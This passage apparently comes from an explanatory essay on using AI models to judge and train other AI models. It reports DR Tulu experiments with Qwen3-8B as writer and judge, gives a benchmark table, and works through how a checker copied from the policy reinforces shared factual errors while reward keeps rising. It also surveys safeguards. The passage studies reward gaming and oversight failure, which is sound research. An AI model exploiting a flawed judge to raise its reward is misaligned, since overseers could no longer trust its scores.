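Here the agent does help its overseer, because what it finds can become part of the standard for judging its later reports. With changing criteria, the agent's average score was up to 2 points higher than with the initial criteria alone, and the gap grew during training. The gain is small, and it is indirect evidence that the evaluation improved. Shao and colleagues also found that the runs with the highest training reward didn't always do best on outside benchmarks.

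Another of their runs removed the stronger models. Qwen3-8B, the model from which they had built the agent, wrote the criteria and marked the reports. After 1,000 steps the results were:

| | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B as writer and judge | 85.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4.1 as writer, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 |

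Shao and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on a stronger model, since the average score with Qwen3-8B's supervision was only 1.3 points lower. Amplification needs results like this, in which copies of a weak model train a better one by comparing several reports and consulting search results. But nearly all of the gain from Qwen3-8B's supervision was on ScholarQA, and the other three benchmarks rose by only 0.1 to 1.6 points. ScholarQA also grades citations, and a separate citation reward was active for the first 650 steps, though in another test, continuing a run with or without that reward made little difference. GPT-5 had also written the examples that the agent imitated before reinforcement learning began, so much of what the agent learned had already come from a stronger model.

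The judge in that run was the model the policy started from, and it stayed fixed as the policy improved. A second round would use the trained agent as the judge and test whether the next agent came out better. Shao and colleagues leave it to future work to use the model being trained as its own judge.

### Mistakes that the policy and checker share

Using a copy of the trained policy as the next checker can reinforce the policy's mistakes, because the copy is likely to make the same factual errors. A separate checker reduces this danger. Suppose the policy writes eight answers about a hospital, and five give the same wrong opening year. A copy of the policy checking them from memory will probably accept the year that the policy usually gives. If the five wrong answers earn 1 and the three right ones earn 0, the GRPO advantages are about +0.8 for each wrong answer and −1.3 for each right one,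 so training makes the correct year less likely. The updated policy then gives the wrong year more often, and the next checker is more likely to accept it, so the reward keeps rising as the mistake becomes more entrenched.

An error that appears in all eight answers is even harder to notice. Every answer gets the same mark for the opening year, so the error doesn't affect the advantages. In DR Tulu's system, every report would fail a new criterion requiring the correct year, so the criterion would be dropped because it doesn't distinguish between the reports. Criteria from the initial search would be kept, but they would cover the year only if that search had found it.

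All the systems that come close to a loop rely on something outside the model to limit such errors. The 2018 experiments used elementary questions with guaranteed answers, KLCF checks the model's claims against Wikipedia before training, Kimi K2's critic learns from answer keys, and DR Tulu's criteria draw on search results. Other designs restrict the judge or when updates can happen. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), which revises an agent's rubrics together with the software around the agent, tells its judge not to guess whether a task succeeded and to quote the step that broke a criterion. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward on counterexamples before use, accepts a repair only if the reward still handles the earlier cases, and freezes the reward while it is in use.

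These precautions work best against mistakes that someone can recognise. For example, a developer who notices that the checker accepted a wrong year can add a counterexample. But if the policy and all its copies wrongly predict how patients would move through a redesigned hospital, there may be no page or answer key that shows the error.
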